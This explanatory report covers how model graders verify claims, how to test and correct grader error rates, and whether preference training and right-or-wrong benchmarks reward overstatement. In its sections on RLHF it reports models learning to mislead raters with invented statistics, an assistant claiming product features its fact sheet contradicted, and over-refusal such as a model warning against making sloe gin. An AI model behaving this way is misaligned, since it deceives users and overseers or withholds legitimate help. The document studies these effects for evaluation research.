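Some model graders accept a claim because it shares words with the evidence. *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?* (2026) found this fault in a small model trained to check claims. The model also mixed up times and sometimes rejected a claim because the evidence didn't explicitly state every part of it.

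A grader can also be too strict about quantifiers. *From Tables to Quantified Statements* (2026) describes a program that checked the statement "Most employees have a performance rating of 4.0 or higher" against a table. The program found one employee with a rating of 3.8 and rejected the statement, as if "most" meant "all".

A grader that rejects more claims isn't necessarily better. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026) compared three models on scientific claims. Of 152 claims that the evidence contradicted, Mistral accepted 57, Llama 3.1 accepted 32 and Qwen3 accepted only 2. But Qwen3 failed to accept 289 of the 858 claims that the evidence supported.

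The same study added a second checker, a smaller model trained only to judge whether one text supports another. When it agreed with Qwen3, their shared verdict was right 91% of the time. But a rule for merging the two models' verdicts corrected only 11 of Qwen3's mistakes and overturned 133 correct verdicts. The models' disagreements are more useful for choosing which claims a person should check.

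Arithmetic is easier to check. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, describes a system that compares financial claims with filed accounts and tests them with a logic program. The system accepted none of 600 false claims, while rival systems accepted between 6 and 92.

### Combining the verdicts

If a grader scores an answer by the share of its claims that are correct, an answer with one wrong claim out of 20 scores 95%, whether the mistake is about where Washington lived or how much ibuprofen is safe. Failing the whole answer if any claim fails penalizes small slips too heavily and compounds the grader's own mistakes. If a grader wrongly flags 5% of sound claims, and these mistakes are independent, it will fail about 64% of perfect answers with 20 claims (1 − 0.95^20).

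The strict rule is more reasonable within a single sentence, because a sentence that asserts three things is false if any one of them is false. In an example from *CREDENCE* (2026) about the degeneration of nerve cells, the checker reached the right verdict only after the system split the claim into three parts. The paper describes its rule for combining verdicts in two conflicting ways, once as a majority vote and once as a rule that any refuted part refutes the whole claim. Under a majority vote, two true parts would outvote a false one, and many near-misses would pass.

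The evidence on whether splitting helps at all is mixed:

- In *CREDENCE*, splitting improved accuracy on five sets of claims, by between 0.2 and 25.8 percentage points. The smallest gain was on claims that were already simple.
- Liu and colleagues found that large models did best with short claims left whole. One model scored 87.6 on whole claims and 83.5 with their own splitting method, partly because a single doubtful part could sink a sound claim.
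- *MiniCheck* (2024) found no consistent benefit from splitting, which made checking two to four times as expensive.
- *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) found that splitting raised an accuracy score by 0.06 when each part had its own evidence. On another set of claims, splitting without matching evidence lowered the score by 0.07.

A grader should split long answers but can often leave a short sentence whole. If it splits a sentence, it should search for evidence on each part.

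### Confident wording

People rate speakers who leave out "about" as more competent, and wording can affect how they judge facts too. In a 2023 study, Tom Hosking, Phil Blunsom and Max Bartolo varied how assertive models' answers sounded and found that human annotators overlooked more factual errors in the assertive ones.

Models have similar weaknesses when they act as graders. In 2024, Dongryeol Lee and colleagues found that several models, including GPT-4o, marked answers down for phrases that expressed certainty or doubt, and more heavily for doubt. A year earlier, Lianmin Zheng and colleagues padded answers with reworded copies of their own lists. GPT-3.5 and Claude rated the padded answer above the original 91% of the time, and GPT-4 did so only 9% of the time. All these models are now old, so anyone grading with a newer one should test it for these biases.

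Differences in style can also make a poor grader look good. TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, pairs a true answer with a false one for each question. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, trained a simple classifier on six features of the answers, such as length, hedges and the number of negative words. Without access to the questions, it distinguished true answers from false ones 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In another test, HaluEval, false answers averaged 11.2 words and true ones 2.3, so a grader could do well just by preferring short answers.

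Splitting an answer into plain claims should help the grader by removing much of the style, but it can also remove hedges. If "probably 14 March" becomes "14 March", the grader can no longer tell whether the answer expressed the right amount of doubt. The extracted claim should keep the hedge, and the grader should score the hedge separately from the date.

### What each verdict scale loses

| Scale | What it loses |
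|---|---|
| True or false | Whether there was enough evidence to decide |
| Supported or unsupported | Whether the evidence contradicts the claim or just doesn't mention it |
| Supported, contradicted or not enough evidence | How large the error is, and what kind |
| Several grades from true to false | Which part is wrong |

Min and colleagues labeled relevant facts "supported" or "not supported", and rejected a "partial support" label because annotators might not agree on what it meant. Of the 30 unsupported facts they examined from a search-based model, ten differed from a sentence in Wikipedia by a few words or a date. For example, the model said that a baseball league had named Eric Hacker its Pitcher of the Year, but he was only Pitcher of the Week. The same label also covered seven claims that the Wikipedia page didn't mention and the model may have invented, such as an actress's appearance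 in *Cleopatra*.

Adding labels helps only if the score uses them. In *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a model labels claims as supported, irrelevant, unverifiable or non-factual, but the last three all count as unsupported. Labels can also hide serious errors. For *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* (2026), an investment professional read AI-written memos alongside their sources. Some memos presented as established fact events from outside the period their sources covered. A grader may label such a claim "unverified" because nothing in the sources contradicts it, even if the memo's whole forecast depends on it.

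PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organization, uses six grades: True, Mostly True, Half True, Mostly False, False and Pants on Fire. Mostly True is for accurate statements that need clarification, which suits the sentence about presidents. The sentence about medieval women is harder to grade, since Half True and Mostly False both seem reasonable.

Fact-checkers have the same difficulty. Chloe Lim (2018) compared PolitiFact's ratings with those of the *Washington Post*'s Fact Checker on statements that both had rated. Their agreement was 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The two fact-checkers agreed fairly well on obvious truths and outright falsehoods, but much less in the range of "Half True" and "Mostly False". Sian Lee and colleagues (2023) found better agreement between PolitiFact and another fact-checker, Snopes, with only one conflicting verdict among 749 matching claims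 after adjusting for minor differences in the rating systems. The results suggest that fact-checkers usually agree on whether a claim is broadly true, but not on exactly how true.

A middle grade also doesn't tell the reader much. *Generating Literal and Implied Subquestions to Fact-check Complex Claims* argues that "half-true" is of little use unless the reader knows which half is true. The researchers had annotators break political claims into yes-or-no questions whose answers affect the verdict. For the sentence about medieval women, the questions might be "Could English wives own property?" and "Could widows?" Two graders who would disagree over a "Half True" rating can easily agree on both answers.

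### Testing a grader with matched pairs

An overall accuracy figure doesn't show whether a grader catches near-misses, because most of the errors in the test may be obvious. A better test uses pairs of statements that differ in one respect:

| What changes | Sound statement | Altered statement |
|---|---|---|
| Quantifier | Nearly every US president has lived in the White House | Every US president has lived in the White House |
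| Scope | In England around 1400, wives needed their husbands' consent to make a will | In England around 1400, women needed consent to make a will |
| Date | British troops burned the White House in 1814 | British troops burned the White House in 1812 |
| Number | Light travels at about 300,000 km per second in a vacuum | Light travels at about 330,000 km per second in a vacuum |

Recent benchmarks show some ways to make these pairs. *InFi-Check* (2026) changes a prediction that cinema takings "should still reach" $9 billion into a report that they "reached" it. It also shortens "In France and Italy, he wrote his last work" to "In France, he wrote his last work", and labels the result an error. Some people would call the shorter sentence true but incomplete, so a person needs to check pairs like this.

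*Encyclo-K* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a model to produce about 21,500 false statements from textbook sentences by altering dates, details, scope and other features. Annotators checked the statements' format but didn't need to know the subject. That is risky for near-misses, because changing a statement's scope can easily leave it true.

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs*, had one model write a good answer and then a version of similar length that broke only certain rules. Another model confirmed that the rest of that version still met the standard. People agreed with the labels in 92% of the 100 cases they checked. That is good for an automatic method, but if 8% of the labels are wrong, the test can't distinguish a grader that catches 95% of errors from one that catches 99%.

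A practical version of the test has six steps:

1. Take true statements from reliable sources, on the subjects that the grader will see.
2. Change one thing in each, and keep the length and style the same.
3. Vary the direction of the change. If "every" always appears in the false version, a grader can pass by rejecting that word. "Every US president since John Adams has lived in the White House" is true, and "Only some US presidents since John Adams have lived in the White House" is false.
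4. Have two people who know the subject verify both versions without being told which is the original. Drop any pair they can't agree on.
5. Give the statements to the grader one at a time, in random order.
6. For each kind of change, report how many false statements it caught and how many sound ones it wrongly flagged.

Suppose a grader gets these results on 200 pairs:

| What changes | False statements caught | Sound statements wrongly flagged |
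|---|---|---|
| Quantifier | 18 of 50 (36%) | 2 of 50 (4%) |
| Scope | 22 of 50 (44%) | 4 of 50 (8%) |
| Date | 42 of 50 (84%) | 1 of 50 (2%) |
| Number | 38 of 50 (76%) | 3 of 50 (6%) |
| All | 120 of 200 (60%) | 10 of 200 (5%) |

This grader's overall catch rate is 60%, but it is good with dates and misses most overgeneralizations. The second column matters too, since a grader could catch every false statement by rejecting everything. With 50 pairs of each kind, the catch rates are accurate only to within about 10 to 14 percentage points, so small differences between two graders mean little.

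Grading the same answer repeatedly can also show where a model grader's instructions are unclear. Haas and colleagues had a grader mark each answer ten times, with a lot of randomness, and then read the answers whose marks varied most. One answer was that the astronomer Annie Jump Cannon could classify 180 stars an hour, but the answer key had 200. Marks also varied for hedged answers and for correct answers with extra details. This is an easy way to find problems, but it doesn't replace the pairs, because a grader can make the same mistake all ten times.

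### Correcting a measured error rate

Suppose the same grader now checks a model's answers and flags 14% of the claims. The true share of false claims is different, because the grader misses some of them and flags some sound ones. If p is the true share, then

share flagged = catch rate × p + false-alarm rate × (1 − p).

Rearranging gives

p = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

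= (0.14 − 0.05) ÷ (0.60 − 0.05) = 0.164, or about 16%.

Epidemiologists use this formula, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978, to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

In 1,000 claims, about 164 would be false and 836 sound. The grader would catch 98 of the false ones and wrongly flag 42 of the sound ones. The total of 140 flags is close to the actual number of false claims, but the grader would miss 66 false claims, and 30% of its flags would be mistakes.

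The uncorrected figure also makes models' error rates look closer than they are. If 5% of one model's claims are false and 20% of another's are, this grader will flag about 8% and 16%, so the second model will appear to make twice as many errors as the first when it actually makes four times as many.

The correction is only as accurate as the rates measured in the test. If the grader catches 50% of errors, the same 14% implies that 20% of the claims are false, and if it catches 70%, about 14% are. The mix of errors matters even more. If all the false claims had wrong quantifiers, the rates from that row of the table would give (0.14 − 0.04) ÷ (0.36 − 0.04), or about 31%. The test pairs should therefore contain roughly the same mix of errors as the answers. A researcher can estimate that mix by checking a random sample of the answers by hand, including claims that the grader accepted.

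### A sample rubric

A rubric with separate lines records what is wrong with a claim as well as how serious it is:

| Line | What to check | Example of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | Whether the basic relationship is the right way round | "Raises blood pressure" for a drug that lowers it |
| Scope | Whether the people, places, times and conditions are right | "Women" instead of "wives" |
| Quantity | Whether numbers and dates are within the tolerance | 1812 instead of 1814 |
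| Stated confidence | Whether the wording fits the strength of the evidence | "Probably" for a matter of record |

The grader first needs to know who the reader is. The grader then gives each line one of three marks: "right", "slip" for an inaccuracy that wouldn't matter to that reader, or "wrong" for one that would. The claim fails if any line is marked "wrong". Words like "every" and "most" belong under scope, so that the grader doesn't count one fault twice. If nothing in the evidence corresponds to the claim, as with an invented dissertation title, the grader should mark it "no basis" and skip the four lines.

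Here is the rubric applied to the three example sentences, with a hedged version of the last one:

| Sentence | Reader | Direction | Scope | Quantity | Stated confidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medieval women could not own property | Viewer of a television drama | Right | Wrong: widows and single women could | None given | Right | Fail |
| Light travels at 300,000 km per second | Child asking about lightning | Right | Slip: no "in a vacuum" | Right | Right | Pass |
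| Light travels at 300,000 km per second | Engineer timing signals in a fibre cable | Right | Wrong: light is slower in glass | Right | Right | Fail |
| Every US president has lived in the White House | Tourist at the gates | Right | Slip: Washington | None given | Right | Pass |
| Every US president has probably lived in the White House | Tourist at the gates | Right | Slip: Washington | None given | Slip: the record is clear | Pass |

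All three original sentences are graded "right" for stated confidence because the evidence settles each matter. Their faults are in their scope, so adding "probably" to the sentence about presidents would leave its original fault in place and add another slip, in stated confidence.

The rubric's separate lines also show a developer what to fix. If a model has 30 faults in scope and two in quantity, the developer should work on its generalizations rather than its arithmetic. Nobody has tested this rubric, so two people should first use it independently on about 50 claims and compare their marks line by line.

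## Whether training rewards overstatement

If a grader catches wrong dates but misses overgeneralizations, a model trained on its grades could learn to be careful with dates but not with words like "every" and "all".

A model could learn to overstate from its pretraining text, from the preferences of the people who rate its answers, or from the scoring of benchmarks that its developers want it to do well on. The evidence is strongest for preferences, but most of those experiments were about missing hedges or outright errors rather than claims that are almost true.

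### Copying loose text

A model that has only learned to imitate text should overstate about as often as the people who wrote that text, even though nobody rewarded it for doing so.

Kalai and colleagues note that later training removes some copied errors, such as conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. Near-misses are probably harder to remove because fewer raters notice them.

Their mathematics also suggests how a model could produce near-misses after reading only accurate text. It compares writing a statement with the simpler task of judging whether a given statement is valid. When there are far more false statements than true ones, as with birthdays, the result is roughly

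error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging.

This bound holds for a model whose probabilities match its training text well, as they usually do after the first stage of training. If only two wordings are possible, such as "every" and "nearly every", the factor of 2 drops out. So if the best judge the model could provide misjudges 10% of such cases, the model will choose the wrong wording at least 10% of the time.

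But this result doesn't show that models overstate more often than they understate. A model that can't tell the two wordings apart might write "nearly every" where "every" is correct just as often as the reverse. If models do overstate more often, there must be another cause, either in the training text or in later training.

Some evidence suggests that later training matters. GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy well before reinforcement learning, the stage in which developers adjust a model to earn more reward, but less well afterwards. In the summaries of medical trials, most models generalized more often than the abstracts they were given, which suggests that they weren't simply copying overstatement. However, they were probably also trained on many news articles that exaggerate science, and may have picked it up there.

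None of this work measures how many generics or round figures the training text contains, or tests the effect of removing them. Imitation is an obvious explanation for a familiar phrase like "300,000 km per second", but how much it contributes to almost-true claims in general is unknown.

### What raters prefer

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a reward model to predict which answer people will prefer. The reward model then scores the language model's answers during training. If people dislike a kind of wording, the reward model can learn to give it lower scores.

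*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou et al., 2024) tested how a public reward model scored 30 common ways to begin an answer. Each opening followed a question about a capital city, with the rest of the answer left out. Plain openings, such as "The answer is", averaged 4.03 points. Openings that stressed certainty averaged 0.82, and hedged ones, such as "I think it's", averaged −1.86.

In the human comparisons behind the reward model, hedges appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the preferred ones. Phrases that stressed certainty were also slightly more common in the rejected texts, so the raters seem to have disliked hedges rather than liked confident phrasing.

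Raters preferred about 47% of the hedged texts, so their bias was small. The reward model's bias looks much larger. Under the usual formula, people will prefer an answer that leads by d points with probability 1/(1 + e^−d), so a lead of 5.89 points would mean 99.7%. This comparison is rough because the openings didn't contain an answer, but it suggests that training could turn a slight human preference into a strong one.

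Zhou and colleagues also found that the original GPT-3 and Llama 2 models hedged more often than they stressed certainty, while the versions trained with RLHF did the opposite. Yona and colleagues say models rarely express doubt before this training because they learned from authoritative web text. Both can be true, since hedges can be rare and still outnumber phrases like "I'm certain".

A model can make a guess sound like a fact just by leaving out "probably". In an experiment by Zhou and colleagues, 25 people saw the beginning of an answer to a hard geography question and decided whether to rely on it. They relied on plain openings nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on openings like "I'm certain".

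Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had one group of crowdworkers rate the overall quality of 900 texts while another group checked the same texts for ten kinds of fault. Refusing to answer lowered the quality rating most, while factual errors lowered it much less. Training a model on such ratings therefore rewards answering much more strongly than it rewards accuracy.

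In the study's second experiment, which used 1,500 texts, crowdworkers overlooked more errors in assertive writing. They also thought that cautious texts had more factual errors than ordinary ones. When the researchers checked a sample themselves, they found fewer errors in the cautious texts, apparently because those texts were shorter and made fewer claims.

Hosking and colleagues found a correlation of 0.68 between assertiveness and rated quality, though this may be partly because good answers naturally sound assured. The evidence that training passes a bias toward assertiveness on to models is weaker. At the same rated quality, Meta's Llama 2 13B, trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B, trained on preference scores by a different method. The researchers call this result preliminary because the two models also differ in other ways.

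### Models that learned to convince raters

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested the effect of training directly. They trained small models to answer questions about long stories or to write programs. People then had three minutes to judge an answer about a story, or ten minutes to judge a program. The table shows how often they accepted wrong ones:

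| Task | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, with a reward model made for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, with a general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models became barely more accurate. On the stories, they got better at defending wrong answers, for example by inventing statistics and arguing more consistently.

These figures need a large caveat. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, checked the code and found that it cut the stories so short that 86 to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward model wasn't given the stories at all, so it could score arguments only on whether they sounded plausible, and the trained model couldn't learn which answers were right.

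Chandna and colleagues fixed and reran the version with the general reward model, using a newer language model and the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the model no longer gained reward while becoming less accurate. They didn't repeat the study with human judges or fix the programming experiment, where the code had cut about a third of the problems short.

When Chandna and colleagues put the missing-text faults back and kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance and the model still didn't trade accuracy for reward. The original numbers are therefore weak evidence of how ordinary training affects models, even if the faulty version still describes a rater who has no time to open the source.

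### Later tests of preference training

Newer reward models are still biased against hedges. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five, including the leader on a standard benchmark for reward models. Ideally, according to the paper, a hedge should lower the score of a right answer and raise the score of a wrong one, which matches the ranking in OpenAI's Model Spec, leaving aside abstention. But all five models scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". Hedging the right answer also made them less likely to prefer it to a wrong one, reducing their accuracy by an average of 22.6%.

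This is good evidence that training on preferences can penalize honest expressions of doubt. But the experiment used only one phrase, which hedges the whole answer, and a reward model might give a smaller penalty to a hedge on a single detail, such as "in March 1879, probably on the 14th". The five models were also public and fairly small, so private models at large companies may behave differently.

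Fein and colleagues found another bias that could affect caveats. Older reward models favoured long answers, but several newer ones penalize long answers even when they are right, apparently because their developers overcorrected. The long answers averaged 477 words and the short ones 171, so the test doesn't show that reward models would penalize a caveat as short as "except Washington". A paragraph of necessary conditions might still lose points for its length.

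Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, came closer to measuring overstatement. Their models acted as shopping assistants with a fact sheet about each product. The sheet could say that a phone supported 5G, say that it didn't, or leave the matter open. Before and after RLHF aimed at immediate customer satisfaction, Llama 3 8B claimed that the product had the feature this often:

| What the fact sheet says | Before | After |
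|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

If the sheet doesn't mention 5G, "This phone supports 5G" is an overstatement even if it's true, because the assistant has no evidence for it. If the sheet lists the phone as lacking 5G, the claim is false. Training made both overstatements and false claims much more common. Liang and colleagues also compared the model's claims with the probabilities it gave when asked directly. They concluded that training had made the model less likely to report what it estimated to be true, but hadn't made its estimates much less accurate.

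The experiment rewarded only customers' immediate satisfaction, while large developers usually reward accuracy too, so the 84.5% figure can't be used to predict how commercial assistants behave. The experiment does show that training can change how much a model claims without changing the information it holds.

Liang and colleagues also report more paltering (statements that are literally true but misleading) after training. That result is less certain because a model did the labelling, and people who labelled the same kinds of text agreed with one another only slightly more than they would by chance.

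Preference training can also make a model give less information. Hosking and colleagues asked Llama 2 13B how to make sloe gin and got a warning that this might be illegal, along with advice not to try. Developers had trained the model on ratings of safety as well as helpfulness, which made it far too cautious on this question.

### Why right-or-wrong scoring favours guessing

If a benchmark gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, a model with probability p of being right scores p points on average by guessing and 0 by saying "I don't know". Even guessing someone's birthday at random therefore scores higher on average than saying "I don't know".

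Kalai and colleagues would fix this by telling the model how confident it has to be. The instructions give a threshold t, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. The average score for answering becomes

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero only if p is greater than t:

| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 9 |

(The paper gives the penalty for 0.75 as 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

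*Why Language Models Hallucinate* recommends stating the confidence threshold for answering in a test's instructions, because no single level of caution is best for every test. A model given the threshold can adjust, as students do when they are told that an exam deducts marks for wrong answers. The paper also recommends that established benchmarks adopt this rule, because a separate test of honesty would have little effect if the main rankings still rewarded guessing.

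Epoch AI, a research institute that runs its own tests of models, does the opposite for SimpleQA Verified. After each question it tells the model that this is "a guessing game, not a test" and that "There's no penalty for being wrong." Epoch reports only the share of correct answers, so the instruction describes the scoring accurately.

Epoch added this wording to the question in August 2026 because some models declined to answer far more often than others. Given only the question, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 64% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 2%. The scores therefore reflected both a model's knowledge and its tendency to guess. Epoch tested nine wordings on 12 models, and the one it chose cut the average rate of declining from 15% to under 1%.

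This is sensible for a test of memory. Kalai and colleagues suggest a similar instruction for a threshold of zero, to make your best guess as if taking an exam. It would be a bad rule for training an assistant, because wrong answers harm users. The large drop also shows that declining is partly a matter of policy, because these models could produce an answer in cases where they had declined to give one.

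The argument is weakest in the step from scoring to training. Developers may well choose the version of a model that does best on benchmarks, but Kalai and colleagues don't measure how much this changes the model's behaviour. Santosh Vempala, a co-author, called the work "entirely theoretical" in a 2025 talk. The Claude models are also a partial counterexample, since Anthropic released them even though declining to answer so often must have lowered their scores.

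### When overstating pays

The argument about guessing concerns whether a model answers at all. Overstatement concerns how much an answer claims, as in "Medieval women could not own property." Extending the argument to overstatement requires comparing a strong claim with a qualified one and allowing for errors that the grader misses.

Suppose strong claims of some kind are true 60% of the time and earn 1 point unless the grader catches an error. A qualified version is always true but earns only 0.8, because raters find it less helpful. Let c be the share of false claims that the grader catches, and k the penalty for each. A caught claim loses its 1 point and k more, so the strong claim earns on average

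1 − 0.4 × c × (1 + k).

Overstating pays when this is more than 0.8, which means that c is less than 0.5/(1 + k):

| Penalty k | Overstating pays if the grader catches fewer than |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% of errors |
| 1 | 25% |
| 3 | 12.5% |
| 9 | 5% |

The imaginary grader in the matched-pairs test caught 84% of wrong dates but only 36% of wrong quantifiers. With no penalty, a model trained on the grader's marks would learn to be careful about dates and to write "every" instead of "nearly every". A penalty of 1 would discourage both errors.

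Overstatement is harder to discourage when the strong claim is nearly always true. If the claim is true 90% of the time, a penalty of 1 for each caught error still gives overstating a higher expected score than the accurate claim, unless the grader catches every error. With a penalty of 3, overstating scores higher if the grader catches fewer than half. Near-misses often come from rules of thumb that are right in most cases, so the model is rarely penalized for them.

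Developers can also raise the reward for the qualified claim. In the original example, with a penalty of 1, raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 lowers the break-even point from 25% to 12.5%. Tripling the penalty would have the same effect, but raising the reward doesn't make the model more likely to avoid answering. If both versions earned a full point, however, training would give the model no incentive to make a strong claim even when its confidence was high, and it would qualify everything.

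These numbers are invented, and nobody has shown that real training follows such a simple calculation. Developers can use it to see what to measure: how often strong claims are true, how many errors the grader catches, and how much reward a model loses for an honest qualification.

### Penalties and models that say less

Penalties can change which model looks best. Haas and colleagues published the share of SimpleQA Verified questions that each model got right and the share that it attempted, from which one can work out the score under other rules. Here are five of their 13 models, all from 2025, with scores per 100 questions:

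| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.3% | 43.6% | 1.1% | 11.7 | −75.5 |
| GPT-5 | 50.9% | 43.7% | 5.4% | 7.2 | −80.2 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 19.2% | 16.3% | 64.5% | 2.9 | −29.7 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 17.3% | 23.1% | 59.6% | −5.8 | −52.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.5% | 21.4% | 66.1% | −8.9 | −51.7 |

Claude Opus 4 came seventh of the 13 models on the original F1 score, but it would have come fourth with a penalty of 1 and first with a penalty of 3. With a penalty of 3, though, a program that always wrote "I don't know" would score 0 and beat all 13 models. The models weren't told about these penalties and might have declined more questions if they had been.

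Declining often didn't make a model reliable either. Claude Sonnet 4 declined about two thirds of the questions and still got 63% of the rest wrong. Yona and colleagues plotted the same results and found that models either answered nearly everything and made many errors or avoided errors by declining many questions. No model combined high accuracy with few errors. Epoch's figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro suggest that this split continued into the next generation, though newer models have since come out.

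A heavy penalty also punishes true claims if the grader makes mistakes. Suppose the qualified claim earns 0.8 points, but the grader wrongly flags a share f of such claims. With a penalty of 9, the average reward is

0.8 × (1 − f) − 9 × f,

which is below zero once f is more than about 8%. The model would then do better to say nothing, even about things it knows for certain. With a penalty of 3, f could go up to 21%. A developer should therefore measure false alarms before raising the penalty, especially for carefully qualified sentences, which a hurried grader may mistake for evasive ones.

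Too small a penalty also does harm, because users are slow to recover from a model's overconfidence. Zhou and colleagues had people play 50 rounds of a trivia game with an AI assistant. In one version the assistant was confidently wrong five times during the first 20 rounds, and in another it hedged five right answers. In all the other rounds, its wording matched its accuracy. Players who had seen the confident errors averaged 86% in those rounds, compared with 98% for those who had seen the unnecessary hedges. Each version had only about 25 players, but the result is a reason to penalize a confident error more than an unnecessary hedge.

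Penalties for wrong answers also don't encourage less specific answers if the grader gives those no credit. Partial credit would solve this, as would supervised training on less specific answers.

### Rewards for stated confidence

Another approach is to have the model state its confidence and reward it for being accurate about that too. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), Mehul Damani and colleagues call their version RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. If r is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

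r − (q − r)².

Reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR) scores an answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, then subtracts the squared difference between that score and the model's stated confidence. A model with probability p of being right gets the highest average reward, p², by stating confidence p. At p = 60%, stating 60% confidence gives an average reward of 0.36, while claiming certainty gives 0.20. Damani and colleagues found that RLCR improved calibration without reducing accuracy, whereas ordinary right-or-wrong rewards made calibration worse.

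The rule doesn't train a model to abstain, because p² is never below zero. A model can still guess a birthday as long as it states a tiny confidence. Kalai and colleagues point out that it would sound unnatural for a model to say it is "1/365 certain" of a date.

RLCR is also affected by errors the grader misses. If 60% of strong claims are true and the grader catches only a quarter of the false ones, 90% of the claims will be marked correct. The model will learn to state 90% confidence, and its calibration will look excellent when measured with the same grader.

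Whether RLCR discourages overstatement depends on which answers the grader accepts. If it accepts a qualified claim that is always true, that claim earns 1 point, and the strong claim earns at most 0.81. But a vaguer claim would also earn 1 point, so the model might write "Some medieval women owned property." If the grader requires an exact answer, neither claim earns anything, and the model has to guess.

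Developers can also repair the reward model itself. Fein and colleagues recorded its internal state, a long list of numbers, for hedged answers and for direct ones. They took the difference between the two averages as the direction that represents hedging, then removed the part of each state that lay along it. This reduced the bias in all five models without noticeably harming their general performance. It also made them favour hedges more broadly, though they still preferred direct answers where they had ranked the right answer above the wrong one. Developers who use this repair would need to check that the main model doesn't start hedging everything.

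### Rewards that count detail

For long answers, the obvious reward is the share of claims that the evidence supports. Suppose a model is sure of ten claims and 80% sure of ten more. If it writes all twenty, it can expect a score of 90%. If it leaves out the doubtful ones, it scores 100%, but the reader loses about eight true claims to avoid about two false ones.

*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), by researchers at Meta, reports that training on a factuality score alone made models' answers less detailed or less relevant. The researchers therefore rewarded accuracy, detail and relevance together. On average across six benchmarks, the rate of unsupported claims fell by 23.1 percentage points, the level of detail rose by 23%, and overall helpfulness didn't fall.

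These results show that a developer doesn't always have to choose between accuracy and detail. The reward's effect on claims that are almost true is less clear. "Every president except Washington has lived in the White House" contains more information than the version without the exception, so a grader that counts claims might reward the caveat. But a grader that misses wrong quantifiers would give both versions full marks and might also reward padding.

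*InFact* (2025), by Roi Cohen, Russa Biswas and Gerard de Melo, addresses the opposite of overstatement, which is giving answers that are true but less informative than they could be. For example, "Barack Obama was born in the United States" is correct, but "in Honolulu, Hawaii" is more specific. The researchers trained models to prefer the more informative of the correct answers, and found that this also improved factuality.

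This training rewards detail only if the answer is correct, so it could encourage overstatement only if the grader makes mistakes. For example, "Every US president has lived in the White House" seems more informative than "Nearly every US president has lived in the White House", so if the grader marks both as correct, the training will favour the false one. Before rewarding detail, a developer should test the grader on pairs like this.

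### Separating near-misses from other errors

None of these experiments isolates how training affects near-misses. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers marked whether each text contained a factual error, so a slightly wrong date counted the same as an invented event. Fein and colleagues compared right answers with wrong ones, without measuring how wrong the wrong ones were. Liang and colleagues separated claims that lacked evidence from claims that contradicted it, but the claims were about yes-or-no features, such as whether a phone supports 5G, so the errors weren't near-misses.

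Distinguishing invented facts from overstatements matters because training could reduce one while increasing the other. If a grader reliably catches invented facts but accepts broad generalizations, the model would invent less and might overstate more. The total error rate would fall, and the developer would see only an improvement.

A direct experiment could train two copies of the same model with rewards that differ only in whether the grader checks scope. Both copies would answer the same loose questions, such as "What rights did medieval women have?" Experts who didn't know which copy had written each answer would sort the claims into sound claims, near-misses and outright errors. To have a good chance of detecting a rise in near-misses from 10% to 15% of claims, they would need to check about 700 claims from each copy, and more if errors cluster in the same answers.

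The researchers should also count how many sound claims each copy makes per question. Otherwise, a model that had only learned to say less would appear more careful.
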